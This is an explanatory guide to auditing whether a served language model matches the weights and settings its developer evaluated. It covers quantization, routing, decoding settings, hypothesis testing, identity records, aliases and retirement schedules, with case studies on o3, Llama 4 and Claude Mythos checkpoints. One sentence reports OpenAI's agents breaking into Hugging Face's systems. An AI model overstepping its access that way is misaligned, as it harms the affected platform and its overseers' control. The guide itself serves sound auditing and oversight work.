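# How to verify that a served AI model is the one its developer evaluated

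## What "the same model" can mean

When a developer releases a large language model (a program that generates text), it usually also publishes test results, such as scores on mathematics or coding problems and findings about how the model responds to dangerous requests. People then use a model of that name through a chat app, an API (an application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another), a cloud platform or a reseller. The evaluated model is the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and settings that the developer or an outside evaluator used to obtain the published results. The served model is the weights and settings that answer a user's request. Verifying a served model means establishing whether it is the same as the evaluated model.

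A served model can differ from the one its developer evaluated for ordinary reasons. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes providers that could save money on an expensive large model by answering with a smaller one from the same family, or that reroute requests to a differently tuned variant when the requested model is overloaded. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) adds providers that watermark their output or implement a setting wrongly. These changes affect customers, who don't get what they paid for, and can also put wrong numbers into the research literature, since public benchmarks also test models through third-party APIs, as Gao and colleagues point out.

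### The path of a request

Suppose a user asks an app to summarise a contract. The app sends a request containing the question, the conversation so far, the name of a model and some settings. It usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not see. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* describes these as instructions that the model should follow whatever the user's messages contain.

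The request goes to an endpoint, an address that accepts requests for a named model. The endpoint may belong to the developer or to an inference provider, a company that runs models and sells access to them. These are often other developers' open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. The app may instead send the request to a gateway, an intermediary that passes it on. One such gateway is OpenRouter. According to its *Provider Routing* documentation, it by default compares the model's providers on price, speed and reliability, among other things, and picks one at random for each request, giving more weight to better providers. Two identical requests sent a minute apart can therefore run on different companies' machines. One provider may also run several endpoints for the same model. DeepInfra, for example, offers Google's Gemma 4 31B in an 8-bit version and a "turbo" version.

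The provider's serving software loads a particular checkpoint, the weights as the developer saved them at one point in training, into the memory of its processors. The provider also chooses how precisely to store the weights. Most models use 16 bits per weight, but some providers reduce this to 8 or 4, which is called quantization. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory needed for a model with 70 billion weights from about 140 gigabytes to about 35. Quantization also introduces rounding error in every weight, and OpenRouter warns that quantized models may do worse on certain prompts.

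The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes from the weights a score for every token that could come next. For Llama 3, an open-weight family from Meta, that means 128,256 scores at each step. Decoding settings govern how the software turns the scores into a choice. The main one is temperature. If token v has score s(v), its probability at temperature T is

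$$q_T(v) = \frac{e^{s(v)/T}}{\sum_u e^{s(u)/T}}$$

where the sum runs over all tokens u. Take just two candidates with scores 2 and 1. At temperature 1 the first has a probability of 73%, at temperature 0.5 it has 88%, and at temperature 2 only 62%. The weights are the same in all three cases. A setting called top-p then discards the unlikely tail: at a top-p of 0.7 the first token in the example already covers the required share at temperature 1, so the software picks it every time. Penalties lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared in the text. The software draws a token at random from the probabilities that remain, appends it and starts again, which is why the same model can give two different answers to the same question.

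Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a reasoning-effort setting limits how much. OpenAI lists seven values, from "none" to "max", though not every model supports them all. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, the effort setting also affects how many files Claude models read, how much they check, and how far they continue with a task before returning to the user.

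Safety filters may screen both the input and the output. These are often separate programs, so a refusal may not come from the model's weights. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes classifiers at Anthropic that block some high-risk cybersecurity requests, and OpenRouter passes the refusal to the user unchanged. By default, OpenRouter may also send a request to a provider that does not support all its settings, and the provider then ignores the ones it does not recognize. OpenRouter notes that temperature and top-p no longer have any effect on Claude Opus 4.7, so an auditor who requests temperature 0 still gets an answer, but one generated without that setting.

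The serving configuration is everything on this path, other than the weights, that affects the answer: precision, decoding settings, system prompt, reasoning effort, tools, filters and routing.

### Three claims in one phrase

Saying that an endpoint serves "the same model" can mean that the weights are identical, that both the weights and the serving configuration are identical, or only that the endpoint's answers are statistically indistinguishable from those of the evaluated model. Gao and colleagues define the behavioural claim precisely. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the reference, the trusted source of answers, returns answer y to prompt x, and let Q(y | x) be the corresponding probability for the endpoint. The two are the same on a given set of prompts if P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt in the set and every possible answer.

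One of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose a developer tests a model called Heron at high reasoning effort, and it gets 400 of 500 exam questions right. Endpoint A runs the same weights at low effort and gets 350 right. The claim of identical weights is true of endpoint A, but the other two are false. Endpoint B runs a later checkpoint at high effort and matches the published score of 400. However, it gets 25 questions wrong that the evaluated Heron got right, and 25 right that the evaluated Heron got wrong. All three claims are false of endpoint B, but someone who compared only the scores would not notice. Endpoint C runs a version of Heron with further training on Portuguese contracts. An auditor sends it English arithmetic problems, and the distribution of its answers is identical to the original model's. The behavioural claim is true on those prompts, although the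 weights differ.

Cases like B, where different models get equal scores, are common enough. Cai and colleagues ran five open-weight models and their 8-bit copies on four benchmarks, and most of the scores barely changed: Qwen2-72B went from 37.40 to 37.66 on a mathematics benchmark, and Llama 3 70B from 78.17 to 77.84 on a general-knowledge one. The smallest Llama did drop on mathematics, from 20.43 to 15.24. Endpoint C is probably rarer, because extra training on one kind of text seems to change behaviour on others too. When Gao and colleagues trained a small Llama model further on computer code, their test could detect the change more than half the time even when the prompts asked only for continuations of Wikipedia text.

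Papers differ on whether a quantized copy is the same model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) treats a 4-bit copy as a cheat that leaves the weights the same, whereas Cai and colleagues count a quantized version as an alternative model. Since precision is part of the serving configuration as defined above, it makes sense to describe a quantized endpoint as running the same checkpoint in a different configuration, even though its stored files would not match the original's byte for byte.

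Anyone relying on published results needs the served model to match the evaluated one in both weights and configuration, because the developer obtained the results with a particular combination of the two. For a launch, that configuration is sometimes one that few customers get. Outsiders can usually test only behaviour and have to infer the weights and configuration from it. Requiring an identical configuration from every honest provider would also be unreasonable. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that providers choose their own temperatures, cutoffs, penalties and default system prompts, usually without documenting them, so an auditor has to decide which differences to excuse.

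### What the auditor can see

Two things limit an audit from outside: what the endpoint returns, and what the auditor has to compare it with.

Every endpoint returns text, and some also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it chose and sometimes to the likeliest alternatives. These carry far more information per answer, because text shows which tokens were chosen but not how probable they were. Cai and colleagues found in March 2025 that seven of eleven providers returned log probabilities, from a single value per position up to the top 20 at OpenAI and DeepSeek. Amazon's Bedrock platform, Nebius, Mistral and Anthropic returned none. Log probabilities may since have become less available for closed models, whose weights the developer does not release. OpenAI's reference page still documents up to 20 values per position, but in the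 OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message from the GPT-5 series saying that reasoning models do not support them. The same user did get some from GPT-5.1.

Auditors can get a local copy of the weights only for open-weight models, and most people lack the hardware to run one as large as Llama 3.1 405B. With a copy, the auditor can produce as many reference answers as needed, under known settings. A copy also helps when the endpoint returns only text. The method in *API-TAIL* runs that text through the local weights and computes how probable each token was under the claimed model.

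For a closed model, the auditor has to take the reference from another endpoint, normally the developer's own, or from answers the auditor saved earlier. The auditor may be able to show that a reseller's version differs from the developer's, or that an endpoint has changed since the answers were saved. But neither finding is evidence that the developer's own endpoint runs the weights behind the published results.

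To get further, the auditor needs the provider's cooperation. The provider can share logs or configuration records, let the auditor inspect the weights, or supply an attestation, which is a statement signed by the hardware about which software and data it has loaded.

| What the auditor has | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the answers | Yes | Yes |
| Log probabilities from the endpoint | At some developers, for some models | At some providers |
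| Local copy of the weights | No | Yes, with enough hardware |
| Logs, settings or attestation | If the provider agrees | If the provider agrees |

The literature on audits sorts access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, but writers define these categories differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts log probabilities as grey-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses grey-box to mean having the deployment records, such as logs and system prompts, without the model's internals. It is safer to name the specific information or components an auditor can access than to rely on these labels.

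Developers seldom cooperate with outsiders. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that outsiders' access to the leading models, often only through an API, depends on the developer's discretion. Companies fear for their trade secrets and private data, with some reason. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that people have used API access alone to extract training data and to copy a model's abilities into another. When a company does grant access, it sets the terms. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. According to Goyal and colleagues, they could not query the main model involved.

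Goyal and colleagues simulated audits in which they varied the auditor's access to the model, the number of queries and the size of the auditor's detection program. In one task, the auditor had to detect whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or its response to some other input. Access to the model's intermediate computations was decisive for this task. For estimating how unequally a model treats two groups, more queries and a larger program mattered more than deeper access. Both tasks used small classifiers, so the results are suggestive at best for language models.

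### False alarms, power and p-values

A model samples its answers at random, so even an endpoint that serves the right model will eventually produce different text from the reference. The auditor therefore has to judge whether a difference is larger than chance would explain. The terms for this are easiest to learn with a coin-flip example.

Suppose someone suspects that a coin favours heads. The null hypothesis is the assumption that nothing is wrong, which here means that the coin is fair. The tester decides beforehand to toss the coin 100 times and flag it if it lands heads at least 59 times. A fair coin would be flagged about 4.4% of the time, which is the test's false-alarm rate. If the coin lands heads 60 times, the p-value is about 2.8%. This is the probability of a result at least that extreme if the null hypothesis is true. It is not the probability that the coin is fair, which also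 depends on how common biased coins are.

Power is the probability that the test flags a crooked coin, and it depends on how crooked the coin is. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time in the long run, the rule catches it in about 62% of attempts. If it lands heads 52% of the time, the rule catches it in about 10%, so a pass is weak evidence against a bias that small. Increasing the number of tosses to 1,000, with a threshold of 527 heads, raises the power against the 52% coin to about 34% while keeping the false-alarm rate just under 5%.

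In an audit, the null hypothesis is that the endpoint's answers come from the same distribution as the reference's (P = Q in the notation above), and each sampled answer corresponds to a toss. Gao and colleagues fix the false-alarm rate at 5%. *API-TAIL* uses a broader null hypothesis, that the answers come from the claimed model under any one of a range of legitimate settings, and allows a false-alarm rate of at most 10% at each honest endpoint in its evaluation. A low false-alarm rate is useful only if the test also has power, since a test that never flags anything has no false alarms.

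A flag also doesn't prove that an endpoint differs from the reference. Suppose 90 of 100 endpoints are honest and the other 10 differ from the reference as much as the 60% coin differs from a fair one. The 100-toss rule would flag about four of the honest endpoints and six of the others, so roughly two in five flagged endpoints would be honest.

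## Record what the developer evaluated

An audit starts by recording which weights and settings produced each published score, because one launch announcement can mix results from several configurations and even several models. The best source is the original report from the organisation that ran the test, along with its footnotes and any later corrections, because news reports and comparison charts tend to omit the test conditions.

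### OpenAI's o3 before and after release

In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model it had not yet released. One of the headline results was on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that maintains the puzzles, describes the test in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize tested o3 at two levels of compute on 100 tasks that it keeps private. The model scored 75.7% with 6 samples per task, using 33.5 million tokens, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples per task, using 5.7 billion tokens.

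ARC Prize's table labels the six-sample run "high" and the 1,024-sample run "low". These labels are easy to misread because they refer to efficiency, and the run labeled "high" has the lower score. Some of the listed costs are also unreliable. ARC Prize has repriced the runs twice, most recently in December 2025 at $80 per million tokens. The table's figure of $2,680 for the six-sample run on the private tasks matches that price. The six-sample run on 400 public tasks used 111 million tokens and should cost about $8,900, but the table lists $66,772, apparently left over from the earlier price. Recording token counts is better, since anyone can recompute the cost from them.

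The number of samples belongs in the record because it can change a score a great deal without any change to the weights. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each sample has a 30% chance of being correct, six independent samples have an 88% chance of including at least one correct answer. A system that always recognised its own correct answers would score 88% on such tasks, and one that picked among its six answers at random would score 30%. The record therefore also needs the rule for turning many samples into one answer, which ARC Prize's report on o3 does not give.

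OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025 and confirmed that it was not the model ARC Prize had tested. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), which ARC Prize published six days later, reported that the released model scored 41% on the private tasks at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. The medium run returned answers to only 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. At high effort the model answered just 37 tasks, about 30 of them correctly. That 82% accuracy is close to the preview's, but the score on all 100 tasks could have been anywhere from about 30% to 93%, depending on the 63 missing answers. ARC Prize also noticed that the tasks returned first were easier, and it kept the high-effort result off its leaderboard.

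OpenAI's explanation for the lower scores is reasonable. According to ARC Prize, the company said that the released o3 had less compute for answering than the preview. OpenAI had also tuned the released model for chat and other products and enabled it to process images. It had trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training set, but had not trained the released model directly on the puzzles. Because all of this changed at once, nobody can tell from the scores how much of the drop from 75.7% to 53% came from the weights and how much from the compute. The drop is not evidence that OpenAI secretly swapped models after release. An auditor who wants a baseline for the released o3 should use the April results.

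In its December announcement, OpenAI also claimed a score of over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch tested the released model and published a score of about 10% on 18 April 2025, as Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3*. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* gives Epoch's possible reasons for the difference. OpenAI may have used more compute or a more powerful scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. The two organisations may also have used different problems, since an earlier version of the private set had 180 and the version Epoch used had 290.

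The change of problems probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on the earlier set means 45 of its 180 problems were solved. If all 180 were still in the larger set, a model that solved the same 45 and none of the 110 new ones would score 15.5%. To score 10%, it would have to fail about 16 of the problems that the preview solved. Chance could explain some of those failures, but a different model or less compute is the more likely cause.

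OpenAI did not hide that the result depended on settings. Its December chart also had a lower bar at about 7%, probably for single attempts, but the company did not explain how the two bars differed. According to BusinessGhana, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said after the release that the production model was better suited to real-world use and speed, so its benchmark results might differ.

A similar gap had already appeared with o3-mini, a smaller model. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* contrasts OpenAI's figure of 32%, from a setup that let the model run Python code, with Epoch's 11%. The essay suggests that OpenAI may be better at getting good performance out of its own models. If so, independent evaluators will often report lower scores than developers even when both test identical weights, and an auditor should compare the scaffolds before taking a lower score as a sign of a weaker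 model.

It also helps to record who had seen the questions. OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems at the core of FrontierMath, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI has access to the problems and solutions apart from a holdout set. A score on the holdout problems is therefore better evidence than a score on the rest, although access does not show that OpenAI trained on them.

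### A version of Llama 4 made for conversation

Meta's launch of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 involved two versions of a model that were available at the same time. Because Maverick is an open-weight model, outsiders could compare the two. Meta advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into ratings. On the usual scale for such ratings, the probability that model A beats model B is

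$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

where R is a model's rating, so a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the votes. Maverick's 1417 put it in second place.

Meta earned that score with a different model from the one people could download. Its announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, credited the result to "an experimental chat version". Meta's materials described this version as "optimized for conversationality", according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). LMArena then added the released weights to the site. They ranked 32nd by 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

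The two versions may have been closer than a fall of 30 places suggests, because many models on the leaderboard had nearly the same rating. Part of the experimental version's advantage came from presentation. In the more than 2,000 comparisons that LMArena published, its answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. When LMArena adjusted the ratings for length and formatting, the experimental version dropped from second to fifth, The Decoder reports. Much of its lead remained, so the two versions probably differed in more than presentation.

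Meta replied that it experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was optimised for chat and also did well on LMArena. The Verge noted that Meta had not explicitly broken the site's rules. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model had been customised to appeal to human voters. Meta did disclose the experimental version in the same sentence as the score, but a reader who saw only the leaderboard or a chart would reasonably have taken 1417 as Maverick's rating. Recording the full LMArena identifier, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", next to the score would have kept the two versions distinct.

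Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, said complaints about uneven quality arose because the companies serving Llama 4 needed several days to get their implementations working properly. That may explain some poor early results for the released weights, but not why Meta gave LMArena a different version.

Developers can also pick which version to show. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on LMArena in the month before the Llama 4 launch. Choosing the best of many noisy scores inflates the result even if the variants are equally good. If all 27 had the same true rating and the votes measured each with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues also pointed out that nothing guaranteed that a version on the leaderboard matched the one in the public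 API. Some of them had submitted models to the leaderboard and felt that it had treated those models unfairly.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that it published scores only for publicly available models. This answers the charge of secrecy better than the statistical objection, because a developer can still release the variant that happened to score highest.

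LMArena, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. Its policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, requires a developer that wants a leaderboard score before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release. If the released model differs, Arena removes it pending re-evaluation. Arena also marks a score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. These new votes help with the selection problem because a variant that scored well by luck the first time is unlikely to be as lucky again.

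The written confirmation covers the model, but the April policy also lets the developer choose a system prompt, which can change the style of every answer. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated version of the policy, has no such provision. Neither version describes a test Arena would use to detect that a released model differs. The older *Chatbot Arena Policy* from LMArena was stricter about endpoints run by third parties, which had to be version-controlled and stay unchanged while they were on the leaderboard.

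### One model on two harnesses

A score also depends on how the tester runs and marks the test. After the Llama 4 launch, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models on a combined index of seven tests, began accepting multiple-choice answers worded as "The best answer is A". The index score of Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model that Meta released with Maverick, rose from 36 to 43, while Maverick's rose only from 49 to 50, according to The Decoder.

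A model's score can also depend on the harness, the software that presents tasks to the model, passes its actions back and decides what it sees next. Suppose Heron, the invented model from the exam example, plays 100 puzzle games whose rules it has to work out by trial and error. It wins 60 with a plain harness that works the same way for every model, and 90 with a harness its developer built. The developer's harness controls what Heron can still see during a long game, for example by condensing earlier steps to fit the limited amount of text Heron can process at once. That could make a big difference when Heron has to remember what it has already tried.

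The developer could properly advertise the 90 wins to show what its model can do with the right software around it. But a customer who sends requests to Heron from an app without those features has no reason to expect the same performance. An auditor who repeated the test on a plain harness and counted 60 wins would not have shown that the weights differ.

### Safety tests on early checkpoints

An outside team may need weeks to test a model for dangerous abilities, and if it waits for the final checkpoint, its findings may arrive too late to affect the decision to release. Developers therefore often give evaluators an earlier checkpoint and continue training during the tests. The published findings are then about a predecessor of the served model. Later training may have made the model more capable and may also have removed bad behaviour that the evaluators saw, so an early result is not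 a reliable upper or lower limit on the served model's risk.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported that one checkpoint finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reported that a newer checkpoint finished it in 6 of 10.

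It is tempting to conclude that the success rate doubled. Fisher's exact test checks whether chance could explain the difference. It takes the total of 9 successes in 20 attempts as given and works out how they would be divided between the checkpoints if both were equally good. The probability that the older one gets k of the 9 is

$$P(k)=\frac{\binom{10}{k}\binom{10}{9-k}}{\binom{20}{9}}$$

The numerator counts the ways to place k successes among the older checkpoint's ten attempts and the rest among the newer one's ten. For k = 3 it is 120 × 210 = 25,200, and the denominator is 167,960, so the probability is 15%. The two-sided p-value is the total probability of all divisions no more likely than this one, which includes every division except the two most even, 4 to 5 and 5 to 4. That total is 37%, so equally good checkpoints would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the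 time.

The counts alone therefore do not show that the newer checkpoint is better, or that the two are equal. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, ten attempts with each checkpoint would give a p-value below 5% only about 12% of the time. With 30 attempts each and the same proportions, 9 successes against 18, the p-value would be 3.7%. Small samples are understandable because long cyber tests are expensive, but they mean an auditor should record the counts as well as the percentages. The auditor also has to record which checkpoint was tested, since "Claude Mythos Preview" could refer to either one.

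### Safety tests without filters

Evaluators may also ask a developer to switch off a model's safety filters. If a filter blocks the third step of a model's attack, the evaluator learns that the filter worked that time but not whether the model could have finished the attack. The model's unfiltered ability matters because users may find ways around the filter, the developer may loosen it later, or someone may steal the weights and run them without it. Tests without filters better measure what the weights can do, though tests with filters are more useful for learning what an ordinary user can get from the product.

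In an invented example, a model without filters completes 12 of 20 attack tasks. The public endpoint serves the same weights, but its filters stop 18 of the tasks, so it can complete at most two. An auditor who expected 12 would wrongly suspect a weaker model. The opposite mistake, attributing the filters' refusals to the model, is more dangerous. If a developer reports that its product refused 98% of harmful requests, and separate filters produced most of those refusals, the figure doesn't apply to a company that serves the same weights without the filters.

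Switching off the filters does not remove refusals that the model learned in training. Removing those takes further training, which changes the weights. If evaluators test a version trained to refuse less, the record needs to list it as a separate checkpoint, even if the report uses the product's name throughout.

### What goes into an identity record

Evaluators now document more of this than they used to. After the o3 preview, ARC Prize began requiring reports to include efficiency, such as the cost of computation. Epoch AI runs its own evaluations with consistent, documented settings in Inspect, a software package for testing models, and lists results from outside sources separately. These details matter because every stage of testing involves choices that can affect the final score, as Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* explains. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's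 *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) asks organisations to document their test sets, metrics and testing tools. An auditor needs all of this, plus the details that tie a score to particular weights.

The most exact of those details is a hash, a short string of characters computed from the files that hold the weights. Changing even one bit of a file changes the hash. Anyone can compute the hash of an open-weight model and compare it with the recorded one. The developer of a closed model could publish a hash without releasing the weights, and an inspector who later gained access could check the files against it. The hash covers only the stored files, so the developer needs to record the settings separately. The model's identifier is most useful if it names a snapshot, a version that the developer has promised not to change.

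The table below has one record for Heron's exam result and one for the higher-compute run of the o3 preview. The o3 entries come from ARC Prize's reports.

| Entry | Heron | o3 preview |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 400 of 500 exam questions | 87.5% on 100 private ARC-AGI-1 tasks |
| Identifier | heron-2026-05-12 | "o3-preview" |
| Weight hash | SHA-256, beginning 9c41e07b | Not stated |
| Date | Run on 14 May 2026 | Announced on 20 December 2024 |
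| Tester and endpoint | Developer, on an internal endpoint | ARC Prize, endpoint not stated |
| Precision | 16 bits per weight | Not stated |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 1, top-p 0.95 | Not stated |
| Effort | High | About 172 times the compute of the smaller run |
| Token budget | At most 32,000 per question | Limit not stated; 5.7 billion used in total |
| Attempts | One per question | 1,024 samples per task; selection rule not stated |
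| Scaffold and tools | No tools; system prompt saved with the record | Prompt published; scaffold not stated |
| Filters | Off | Not stated |
| Test data used in training | None, according to the developer | 75% of the public training set |

When a detail is missing, the auditor should write "not stated" and ask the developer. The auditor should not fill the gap with the API's current default, because the default may have changed since the test, and a later reader could not tell the guess from a documented setting.

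## Fix the version under test: snapshots, aliases and retirement dates

The identifier in the identity record is useful only while it refers to the weights the developer evaluated. The auditor must next find out whether it still does and how long it will continue to.

### From a name to a set of weights

A request names a model with a short string such as "gpt-5". The provider's software looks up the string in a table and sends the request to machines that hold the corresponding weights. The provider can edit that table at any time without requiring users to change their programs.

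Developers promise to keep a snapshot unchanged, but an alias is a name that they may point to a newer version. Many snapshot names end in a date, such as OpenAI's gpt-5-2025-08-07, whose alias is gpt-5. Some of Google's aliases contain "latest". According to Google's Gemini API release notes, gemini-flash-latest pointed to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash from 21 January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash from 19 May. Anyone who ran a test through that alias in April and repeated it in June tested two different models.

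A model's name is not a reliable guide to whether the version behind it can change. Google's gemini-1.5-flash didn't include "latest", but Google moved it to a new version in autumn 2024. Anthropic's claude-opus-4-8 has no date, but according to the essay *Nothing Lasts Forever*, Anthropic documents it as a frozen snapshot that will never point to a successor. The same essay claims that OpenAI may change the checkpoint behind its newer names, which end in Sol, Terra or Luna. Both accounts are second-hand, so an auditor should look up the developer's current wording for the identifier under test and save a dated copy.

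### Frozen weights and changing software

A developer's promise to keep a snapshot fixed may cover only the weights. The provider can still change its processors, serving software or filters, which may change the model's answers even though its name stays the same. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* defines a "legacy" model as one that will no longer receive updates. This implies that models at an earlier stage may still receive updates, though Anthropic does not specify what those updates change.

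An API can also drop settings while the model's weights stay the same. The version of Anthropic's API dated 21 October 2026 returns an error for any request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k (a limit on how many candidate tokens the software considers). Earlier API versions reject non-default values only for Claude 4.7 and later models and for Claude Mythos Preview. An auditor can therefore test Claude Sonnet 4.5 at temperature 0 through an older API version but not the new one. The API version belongs in the record next to the model's identifier.

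Providers also return metadata with each answer. OpenAI's chat API has an optional field, system_fingerprint, containing a short code that OpenAI's API reference describes as representing the backend configuration the model runs with. OpenAI meant it to be used with a "seed", a setting that makes the random choice of tokens more repeatable. If the same prompt and seed produce a different answer and the code has also changed, a change in OpenAI's systems may be the reason.

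If an auditor collects 400 answers from a snapshot and the code changes after the first 200, the auditor should analyse the two halves separately before pooling them. But the auditor cannot tell from the code what changed, since either new weights or a new kind of processor could produce a new code. An unchanged code is weak evidence that the weights stayed the same, because outsiders cannot recompute it from the weights and a provider hiding a substitution could keep sending the old one. Google's API has a more direct field, modelVersion, which names the version that answered. This field has exposed at least one redirect, but it too depends on the provider reporting honestly.

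### How much notice developers give

OpenAI commits to at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, such as its Codex models for programming. Previews may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI also reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. The June 2026 version of Google's *Gemini deprecations* lists the earliest dates on which Google might retire its models. Google promises advance notice of the exact date, but the page sets no minimum notice period.

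The table shows some retirements as the developers listed them in mid-November 2026. The two Gemini 2.5 entries come from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's notices. TecAdmin (2026) compiled a calendar from the three developers' pages on 13 November, and it gives the same dates for both entries.

| Model | Notice | End date | Days of notice | What happens to requests afterwards |
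|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 8 October 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 0 | Gemini 3.8 Flash answers |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 (tentative) | 61 | Error |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 29 | Gemini 3.8 Flash answers |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 29 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answers |
| o3, o3-pro and the original GPT-5 family | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 | Error |
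| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 | Error |

OpenAI lists gpt-5 and gpt-5-2025-08-07 for retirement together. In the OpenAI forum thread *Clarification needed*, a developer had asked whether the alias of a smaller GPT-5 model would stay available after its snapshot was shut down. OpenAI lists both names of that model for shutdown too, so switching from the snapshot to the alias would not have extended access.

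The stated minimums are not entirely reliable. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got about three months' notice, half of what OpenAI promises for generally available models, and OpenAI's page does not explain why. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash as a generally available model on 13 August 2026, with an introductory price due to last until the end of the year. Google replaced it 56 days later, with no earlier warning in its release notes. A ten-week audit starting on release day would have ended two weeks after the model was replaced.

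Anthropic has kept to its minimum notice period but no longer goes far beyond it. Its last five notices gave 60 to 62 days, whereas the notice for Claude Opus 3 in 2025 gave 189. Anthropic also publishes the earliest date it might retire each active model. For Sonnet 4.5, an earlier copy of Anthropic's list gave 29 September 2026, a year after the date in the model's identifier. An audit therefore has the most time if it starts soon after the model's release.

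Access can also close before the listed date. The June list gave 16 October 2026 as the earliest shutdown for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, but on 18 September Google restricted both to customers already using them. An auditor who opened a new account after that could not test them. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, customers already running the model in their products also reported errors while the October date was still listed.

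A developer's retirement dates apply only to the platforms it runs itself. Anthropic notes that Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude on Google Cloud set their own schedules. GitHub (2026) announced that its programming assistant, Copilot, would drop Sonnet 4.5 on 1 September, three months before Anthropic's date. *Scheduled for Retirement*, from the reseller T-Systems, lists Claude Opus 5 for withdrawal on 30 November 2026, although Anthropic has not announced its retirement. Dates can also differ between a developer's app and its API. OpenAI took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT's model menu in February 2026, eleven months before the API shutdown. Retirements are sometimes postponed. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record an extension of more than five months for an image model.

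### An error or a different model

At OpenAI and Anthropic, a request for a retired model fails. Google Cloud typically returns a 404 ("not found") error. On the Gemini API, however, Google has kept several old names working and answers with a newer model. Microsoft has done something similar on Azure. It scheduled automatic upgrades of standard GPT-4o deployments from 9 March 2026, three weeks before their retirement date, according to Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*.

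A redirect is convenient for a company whose app has to stay online, but it can spoil an audit without anyone noticing. Take Heron, the invented model that got 400 of 500 exam questions right when its developer evaluated it. An auditor repeats the exam at 50 questions a week for ten weeks. After week eight, the provider redirects Heron's name to a successor that gets 90% right. If a fraction f of the answers comes from the successor, the expected accuracy is

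$$(1-f)\,p_{\text{old}} + f\,p_{\text{new}} = 0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.82$$

The auditor can expect about 410 correct answers. An unchanged Heron's score has a standard deviation of about 9 answers, so 410 looks like a successful replication of the original 400 correct, even though a fifth of the answers came from another model. If the provider had returned an error instead, the auditor would have received only 400 answers, all from Heron.

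The replacement may belong to a different class of model. In June 2026 Google recommended a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro as the successor to Gemini 2.5 Pro. From 1 December it will instead send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, from its lighter and cheaper line, and charge Flash prices. Some requests will probably fail because the newer model does not accept certain older settings, such as a numerical budget for reasoning. An auditor can't rely on such failures to reveal the replacement, since a plain question with default settings will go through.

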